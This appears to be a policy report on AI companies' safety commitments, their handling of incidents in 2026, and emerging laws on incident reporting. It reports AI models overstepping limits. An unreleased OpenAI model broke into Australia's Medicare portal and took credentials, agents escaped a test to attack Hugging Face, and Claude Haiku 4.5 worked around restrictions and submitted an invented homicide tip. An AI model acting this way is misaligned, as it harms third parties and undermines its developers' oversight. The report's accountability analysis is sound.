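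Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment does badly on the first question. By February 2026 the company had learned that rivals wouldn't wait and that governments wouldn't make them, but it hadn't learned that powerful models were safer than it had thought. What it learned about rivals and governments is still relevant, because a pause doesn't protect anyone if it only lets less careful rivals catch up.

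But Anthropic already had rivals in September 2023, so it could have foreseen the competition and promised then to pause only if they did too. Instead, it made the stronger promise and benefited from it for more than two years. Other people may have relied on that promise, including staff who chose the company for its caution and perhaps the California legislators who softened SB 1047 at Anthropic's request.

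The replacement also has a different effect. The public can learn from a risk report that a model is dangerous, whereas a pause would have kept the company from building it. Anthropic made the revision openly, and may even have been right to make it, but it still broke its original promise. The revision can fairly be called learning only to the extent that Anthropic learned what it would have to give up to keep that promise.

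OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the top thresholds. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI said the old framework no longer covered enough of the risks, and the measures it announced that day were stricter. The test will be whether the new framework still requires the company to stop at some point. The 2025 version had already loosened the rules in one respect. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

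### Which promises companies kept

Companies most often kept the White House commitments that were easy to meet or good for business. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information about safety, but Wang and colleagues could confirm that only seven shared information about risks through one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every kind of danger on the White House's list. No company received credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

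Companies have been fairly reliable about publishing the documents they promised when the idea was their own. After launching Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Companies have been less reliable about keeping promises about timing and resources, because it is easy to explain away a late report or a failure to provide a promised fifth of the computing budget.

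Companies have had to act on their promises to stop too rarely for the percentage kept to mean much. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made such a promise, and all four had weakened or dropped it by June 2026. Two months later, OpenAI acted on its weakened promise.

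## How did companies behave when their AI systems did harm?

After an accident, a company usually knows more than the people it has hurt, and sometimes only the company knows that anything happened. It has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced that decision in 2026, after their models did things on other people's websites that nobody had asked them to do.

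### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The model got into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance.

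The best evidence of what happened next is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister presented to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The table relies on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which sets out the documents in order, and takes some of the later dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Dates are in Australian time, except in the last row. The breach happened while it was still 18 June in the United States.

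| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia at 2.42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | They start to verify the flaw and to secure the portal | 87 |
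| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 23 September (New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | About 97 |

OpenAI says the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote new files. The company found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The government also believes it had not, but Bot Mutiny points out that nobody independent has confirmed this. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the model's activity logs by early October.

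OpenAI's models also reached three other public bodies in June. The models retrieved system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and survey totals from a reporting system of Victoria's health department. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get past access controls and failed, and the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public already. OpenAI says the models did not access individual records in any of these cases.

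### Who was slow?

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its model had done. It found the breach only because it had begun searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after another of its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Its monitoring in June had failed. But the agency hadn't noticed the breach either, and it might well never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't searched.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a full account. A full account is useful, but Services Australia urgently needed to know only that its portal had a flaw and that a machine had already exploited it. Anyone else who found the flaw in those four weeks could have exploited it too.

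OpenAI delayed its warning for the sake of completeness, but the warning was still wrong about something a security team would want to know immediately. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

OpenAI's choice of inbox is partly defensible. Services Australia set up the inbox for members of the public who spot security flaws, and White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that, according to OpenAI's Jason Kwon, staff saw the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A security researcher who found a flaw in someone else's website would do roughly the same. But OpenAI's own model had exploited this flaw, and Kwon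 accepted that the company should have gone directly to government officials.

OpenAI had at least one chance to disclose the breach in person. Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention it. Either Altman knew and kept quiet, or his staff had documented a break-in at a foreign government's health agency weeks before and hadn't told him. Kwon's admission that internal communication "could have been much better" makes the second more likely. That explanation is more forgivable for Altman, but it suggests that OpenAI had no reliable way to get such news to the people who could act on it.

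The government was slow too. Its staff took about 36 hours to see the email, and then a weekend passed before they began to verify it. Some delay at this stage is reasonable, because a prime minister who was alerted to every unverified tip would soon start to ignore them. That reason no longer applied after 15 September, because the agency had confirmed the flaw, yet the AI Safety Institute, which exists to understand such incidents, heard about it four days later. OpenAI had offered in its first email to brief the agency and supply evidence, but the agency took 12 days to accept. In the tabled messages, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

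OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest, and the prime minister's office learned of it 38 days after that date. OpenAI was responsible for 29 days of the delay, so Albanese was right that the company took far too long. His own government was responsible for the other nine days, about a quarter of the total.

The government may also share some blame for the breach. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that security researchers doubted whether the agent had needed to hack anything, because archived versions of the website suggest that the government had misconfigured it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unclear whether the word "hack" applied. These doubts came before OpenAI admitted, in a fuller statement, that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. If the government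 did misconfigure the portal, a prompt warning was even more important.

### When does a company have to tell anyone?

OpenAI told the four agencies its models had accessed on three different dates, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, when the Medicare breach was already public.

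The company's explanation for the last of these was that the incident fell below its threshold for disclosure, because what the agents did there "seemed consistent with public access". That is true of the statistics they downloaded, but not of their attempts to get past the access controls, which the institute would surely have wanted to hear about even though they failed. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't otherwise explain what its thresholds are. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company applied its rule correctly, or how many similar incidents it has decided not to mention.

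Some threshold for reporting to an agency is unavoidable, because a company that searches billions of runs will find many trivial oddities, and an agency that received them all would stop reading. But a company whose model misbehaved has an interest in setting the threshold high, so it is badly placed to set it alone and in private.

### The hearing in Sydney

The companies declined a chance to explain themselves in parliament before the Sydney hearing. After the breach became public, a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres wrote to Altman and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both companies cited the short notice, and that Anthropic's invitation had arrived late the previous week. The Senate hearing never took place. A few days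 is little time for a chief executive to get from California to Canberra. Someone from Anthropic's Sydney office could have driven there in time, but the company has mostly hired for sales and support in Sydney and may not have had anyone local who could answer questions about how it tests its models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sent representatives to Australia for the 6 October hearing of Parliament's joint committee on AI, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), though OpenAI sent Kwon in place of Altman. Kwon opened with an apology. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and would monitor new models more closely during training. Pearlman quotes him as saying that the company had learnt "it is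 better to inform, even with partial information". Outside, he read a statement to reporters and took no questions.

Kwon also said that OpenAI would support tighter regulation, including mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic had already endorsed California's SB 53, so the two companies' positions are probably similar. Neither gives up much by supporting mandatory reporting in Australia, because both already have to report serious incidents in California and the Australian government hadn't yet proposed a deadline or a penalty. White reports that Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, thinks companies calling for new rules may not realise how far existing ones apply to them.

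The hearing made OpenAI explain itself in public, which is part of accountability, but the committee had no power to fine the company and had limited time and expertise. Members spent most of the morning on copyright, and in the afternoon Kwon gave a 60-second pitch for the benefits of AI at an opposition member's invitation. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, wrote the next day that it was disappointing that members hadn't asked Kwon harder questions. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reports that the committee's deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied any. The senator's irritation is understandable, but his question lends some support to Walsh's complaint. A committee that relies on a volunteer for its questions lacks policy capacity, which benefits the witness.

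### What did OpenAI's response cost?

OpenAI's apology is weak evidence that it cared, because apologising is easy and a company that didn't care would also have apologised once the prime minister had denounced it from New York. Some of OpenAI's other actions are better evidence, either because they were expensive or because the company took them before Australians knew there was anything to apologise for.

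| Act | Timing | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Search old runs for other victims | After the Hugging Face break-in became public, before anyone in Australia knew of a breach | High |
| Tell Services Australia | Before the breach became public, but at least 29 days late | Little money, but a serious risk to its reputation |
| Cut research models off from the live internet | After Hugging Face; announced in late September | Probably substantial, since it limits what models can practise |
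| Apologise and send Kwon to Sydney | After exposure | Low |
| Set up a local taskforce and offer credits for cyber defence | After exposure | Modest |
| Support mandatory reporting | After exposure | Low until there is a bill |

The search is the most impressive part of OpenAI's response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, and the company could expect the search to turn up only bad news about itself. An uncommitted company would have searched less thoroughly. OpenAI was under pressure, because it confirmed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face announced it, and customers wanted to know what else had happened. Still, OpenAI could have answered them with a much smaller search.

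OpenAI also kept finding incidents. Shortly before the hearing, it disclosed another, at the national parks service in New South Wales. Each disclosure made the episode more embarrassing for the company. Honest reporting has this drawback because a developer that reviews everything and reports six breaches looks worse than one that reviews nothing.

OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so its models now use stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and urgently alerted staff. The block is a real constraint if it works as described. Outsiders have to take the company's word for both claims, but OpenAI could easily let someone check them, for instance by having the AI Safety Institute stage an intrusion and time the alert.

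OpenAI's Australian taskforce will consist of local experts who don't work for the company. It is due to propose better rules for reporting AI incidents, and ways to secure government systems, before the end of 2026. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) presents work with Australia on how to identify and disclose AI incidents as a way of taking accountability. The experts may well have good ideas, but the taskforce does little to make OpenAI accountable, because the company created it and can ignore its advice without penalty. The taskforce also gives OpenAI some influence over the rules for reporting its own failures, while the government is planning a regulator that could write those rules itself.

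The credits come from a $1 billion OpenAI fund for cyber defence and may be useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. This gave it commercial reasons to be generous in Australia that it might not have had in a smaller market.

### Anthropic's own incidents

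Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee at the same hearing that staff had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case of a Claude model interacting with Australian government systems without authorisation. If they had found one, he said, Anthropic would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman took this remark as an implied criticism of OpenAI.

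Three days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

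Anthropic may have met Orr's standard of "a matter of days" despite the two-month delay. The two months cover both detecting the tip and reporting it, and Orr was presumably talking about how soon Anthropic would report a breach after finding it. We can separate these stages for OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. If Anthropic discovered the tip near the end of the two months and called the police within a week, it met Orr's standard. If it knew for a month, it behaved much as OpenAI had. The police had reason to be annoyed either way, because a false lead can waste detectives' time whether or not the company knows about it.

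Orr's statement about Australia is consistent with the October report, which covered other places. But Anthropic must have nearly finished the report when he spoke. A committee judging whether these companies notice what their models do would have learned more from the Philadelphia case than from the absence of an Australian one.

The two incidents differ in other ways. OpenAI's model entered a system without authorization and took internal files, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lied on a form that anyone can use. The Medicare breach was the more serious security incident, though inventing evidence about a killing was also troubling, and the tip had no effect only because a spam filter caught it. OpenAI's model was an unreleased prototype without the usual safeguards, whereas Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. Anthropic announced its own incident, while the Australian prime minister announced OpenAI's.

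That last difference favours Anthropic, with some qualifications. By October, OpenAI's troubles had shown every developer what happens to a company that waits for someone else to break the news. Anthropic was also less open in July, when it revealed that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations. Smalley and Greig report that it has not named them, so outsiders can't ask the organisations how soon they heard or whether they agree with Anthropic's account. The organisations may have wanted to remain anonymous. OpenAI, despite its delays, eventually named the Australian agencies and described what its models took from each.

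Both companies responded with a similar precaution. Anthropic called the effects of its incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have avoided this step, which makes the evaluations less realistic.

Orr couldn't say whether Anthropic's customers had used Claude against Australian government systems. Bot Mutiny reports that he cited the company's "zero data retention" policy, under which it keeps no record of certain customers' use. Those customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but the policy also prevents Anthropic from warning anyone about conversations it hasn't kept.

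### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

OpenAI had already faced a harder version of the same problem in Canada, involving a user's behaviour. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations about gun violence on the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and some wanted to. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

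Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed to hear of no substantial new safety measures. Within days, OpenAI wrote to him that it would apply more flexible criteria for referring users to the police and set up a direct line to the police. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Altman apologised to the town in April.

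As in Australia, OpenAI changed its rule only after the public had learned what the old one allowed. But the Medicare failure was worse. In that case, OpenAI knew about something its own model had already done, and no customer's privacy was at stake. In the Canadian case, it had to guess what a person might do, and a wrong guess would have sent police to someone's home because of a private conversation.

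The privacy argument against wider reporting depends on how rare such attackers are. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom will commit a serious attack this year.

- With a low threshold, the company reports nine of the ten, and also reports one in every 10,000 harmless users. The police receive about 10,009 reports, of which nine matter, or roughly one in 1,100.
- With a high threshold, it reports three of the ten and one in every million harmless users. The police receive about 103 reports, of which three matter, or one in 34. The company says nothing about the other seven attackers.

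The 10,000 harmless people include novelists, frightened teenagers and people who are angry with an ex-husband. If they were referred to the police, some would face an armed officer during a crisis, and others would hear about it and stop confiding in anything or anyone. OpenAI made a similar argument, saying that excessive referrals to the police can distress young people and their families. The argument is serious, and the company's interest in protecting its reputation doesn't make it less so.

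It supports a high threshold better than it supports this one. The word "imminent" is a problem here, as it is in Anthropic's draft bill, because someone may describe an attack in June and carry it out in February. OpenAI was also judging the conversations with little other information. The police had been to the attacker's home before over mental health concerns, and had at one point removed guns that later went back to their owner. OpenAI presumably knew none of this. A conversation that looked ambiguous to its staff might have looked different to an officer who knew this history, or the officer might have done nothing, as often happens with people the police already know.

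Instead of reporting everyone who writes something violent, a company could report only the cases in which its trained reviewers disagree about the danger, as they did here, and let someone with access to police and health records decide whether to act. That would still send some harmless people's conversations to the authorities. A country would have to decide how many it would accept for a chance of stopping an attack, a decision that a group of OpenAI employees made for Canada in June 2025.

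## What turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable obligation?

A voluntary promise becomes an enforceable obligation when someone outside the company can decide what it means, check whether the company kept it, and penalize the company if it didn't. A company that interprets its own promises can usually conclude that it kept them. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself which Australian agencies to tell about its models' intrusions, and how dangerous a ChatGPT user had to seem before it called the police. Several kinds of law can give outsiders these powers, some as old as consumer protection law and some that took effect only in 2026.

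### Laws on safety frameworks and incidents

California's SB 53 turns a developer's own safety framework into a rule the state can enforce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and has officials check it. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further, because the law itself requires developers to reduce the risks.

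| Law | What a large developer must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services takes the reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
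| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test for and reduce large-scale risks; keep the model secure; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, the power to fine in August 2026 |

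A company with revenue of $50 billion faces a maximum penalty of $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue, so California's law will have to work mainly through publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. They have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then do what they said. This puts cautious companies at a disadvantage if they make specific promises. A developer that promises ten specific tests before each release can break the law by skipping any one of them, but it can hardly break the law if it only promises to test "where appropriate".

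An early dispute was about this sort of wording. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the High level for hacking ability. The watchdog said that OpenAI's framework then required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI denied that the framework required them for this model. Before 2026, the two sides could only have argued about this online. Now California's attorney general can ask a court to decide what the framework means, though OpenAI wrote it and can make the next version clearer or vaguer.

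SB 53 worked less well in July, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part, but a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most kinds of critical incident under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, which counts only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Pho writes that the law's author, Scott Wiener, regrets that the state didn't adopt his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI has since asked the state for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

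The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside the law too, since it injured nobody. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so if it had counted, California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline would have required one by 15 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Under these laws, reports go to the state government, and the victim may hear nothing. California also exempts the reports from public-records law and will publish only a yearly anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Services Australia could read that summary without realising that one of the incidents had happened on its own server.

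The EU's rules cover any company that offers a model in Europe, and companies based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. It gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. Mistral had faced no penalty for ignoring the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but it could be penalized for ignoring the EU's strictest rules if its models are capable enough to fall under them.

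The American laws may not last in their present form. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. A federal law could be stricter than California's, but if it overrode state laws and imposed few requirements on developers, some of their obligations would become voluntary again.

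### Lawsuits over misleading safety claims

A company can also create a legal obligation by advertising. American states have consumer protection laws against misleading business practices, which cover claims about safety as well as price. The company must not mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the decision to buy or use the product. The state's attorney general investigates and can demand internal documents. To win, the state usually doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive.

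Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Texas's suit names Sam Altman as well as the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

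OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet tested either side's account. But OpenAI's response doesn't fully address the allegation, because a company can have better protections than its rivals and still have told parents that its product was safer than it was, and protections added in 2026 wouldn't make a 2024 advertisement true.

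The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a state law allows $10,000 per violation and an advertisement misled 50,000 families. The company could owe $500 million if each family counts as a violation, but only $10,000 if the advertisement counts as one. A court can also order the company to stop making the claim, which may matter more to a company that sells mainly on its reputation.

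Deception law protects people who might rely on what a company says. A patient whose records are on a government server has probably never read OpenAI's advertising, so the law does little for her. It also can't force a company to speak. Most courts would find "Safety is our priority" too vague to call false, but a prosecutor can check "we test every model for this danger before release." Lawyers may therefore advise their clients to say less, which is a good reason to combine deception law with compulsory disclosure, as SB 53 does. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, developers' new duties include not lying about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks. The statute makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities shouldn't lead to a fine.

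### Public benefit corporations and trusts

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written public purposes into their legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI's main business became one in October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

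Hardly anyone can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for getting the balance between profit and public benefit wrong. Delaware gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would together need shares worth $10 billion. Shareholders with that much invested will seldom sue directors for putting profit first. Directors owe no duty to the public as such, and the law protects almost any informed decision by a director with no personal stake in the result. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. The structure therefore protects directors who want to give up some profit for safety but does little to make reluctant ones do so.

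Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their special shares let them choose and remove some of its directors, a power designed to grow until it covers a majority of the board. They can remove directors who neglect safety, a more serious penalty than a bad score on an index. But the public can't enforce the trust's terms, though the company and some of its shareholders can. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while the trust was in place. The trustees may have thought that decision wise, or disliked it and chosen not to act, but someone who had relied on the promise had no claim against them.

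OpenAI's structure gives public officials a larger role. A charity controlled the company, and states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged its restructuring in court. They agreed not to in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
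- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the charity's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the charity's board can demand precautions and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must give notice before major changes to its governance.

The committee's power to stop a release resembles the outside veto that would make a good costly signal, but the committee isn't really outside, because the charity that appoints it owns about a quarter of the company and gains when the company grows. The attorneys general are more independent and could sue if OpenAI broke its word. But they have many other duties, and Delaware voters are unlikely to choose an attorney general based on views about model releases. It is hard to tell what the conditions have achieved so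 far, because the notices go to the officials rather than the public.

### Outside testers and whistleblowers

All these routes need someone who can discover that a company has broken a rule. According to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis, an early version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the final bill as weaker after lobbying by the industry. California developers must now say how they use outside assessors, if they use any. The EU's code is stricter, since developers of the most capable models must normally bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to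 one already shown to be safe.

California may yet restore the idea in a stronger form. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects this bill, AB 1, to pass in some form and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model to help build the next. An on-site auditor could notice that a team had skipped a test, which nobody would learn from a published framework. But auditors who work beside the same team every day might become less independent, so the law should probably make them rotate,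 and shouldn't let companies choose them.

Employees already have the access that auditors would need, and they usually learn of problems first. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. An employee punished for reporting can sue, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal costs.

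Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had reduced the number of people the law's whistleblower protections cover. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It doesn't protect contractors, or an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a problem. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if she reports a crime or a breach of regulations. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do something alarming without its developer breaking the reporting rules, and it may be unclear to her whether either law would help in such a case. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

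### Australia's move from expectations to law

Australia had none of these AI laws when it learned of the Medicare breach. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) described existing law as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. By July this position had begun to shift. The government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on its expectations of data centres, according to Albanese, Ayres and Charlton in *AI in Australia's interests*. On 20 July it also listed five priorities for consumer safety, including a legal duty on companies to build in safety from the start, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

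The breach sped this up. On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review it had ordered in September. It initially withheld the rest of the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The full text, which appeared later, calls OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. In it, PM&C, the prime minister's department, argues that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should give them equally strong reasons to be safe.

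The same day, Albanese announced a regulator and six standards. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
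- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change.

Several of these resemble things companies already say they do, except that an official could demand proof. The first may be the most useful, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased prototype, and a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

The plan still leaves a good deal open.

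| Question | What the government has said | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | All frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia | Where "frontier" begins, and what counts as operating |
| What must they report? | Cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, rapidly | The deadline, and whether near misses count |
| Who checks? | A new regulator, with the AI Safety Institute testing models | Staff, money and legal powers |
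| What is the penalty? | "Significant" financial penalties | The amount, and whether some breaches become crimes |
| When does it start? | A bill should reach Parliament in 2027 | The start date, and what Parliament will change |

Even mandatory reporting is less settled than the announcement suggested. Albanese told reporters that companies would have to report, but he accepted a recommendation only to "consider" a compulsory scheme with deadlines. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have told Parliament they would welcome such a law, so it should be one of the easier parts to pass.

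The deadline could do harm if it runs only from when a company discovers an incident, because a company that never ran a search like OpenAI's would have nothing to report. The law therefore needs to require companies to monitor for incidents as well as report them, or it will give them a reason not to look. Another recommendation addresses part of this problem by asking for protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Australia already has similar "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. Such a rule should protect the act of reporting without excusing the conduct, because a company that could avoid every penalty by reporting would report and change nothing else.

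Most contentiously, the review asked officials to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company "fails to take reasonable steps" to stop it. Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused intended, which is an awkward test for a model, or for executives who did not know it was breaking into a server. Liability for the new offence would depend on what precautions the company had taken. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose agents bribe foreign officials. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded", as Information Age reported. But nobody yet agrees on what reasonable steps are for a frontier model. A jury could end up setting the standard after the event, so engineers would not have known beforehand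 what it required.

The government hasn't said whether the Medicare breach would have broken the planned laws, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it's unclear whether the breach broke any existing ones. Drafters could test a bill by asking whether it would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by the end of August. If it wouldn't have, they should probably rewrite it.

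### How much leverage does a host country have?

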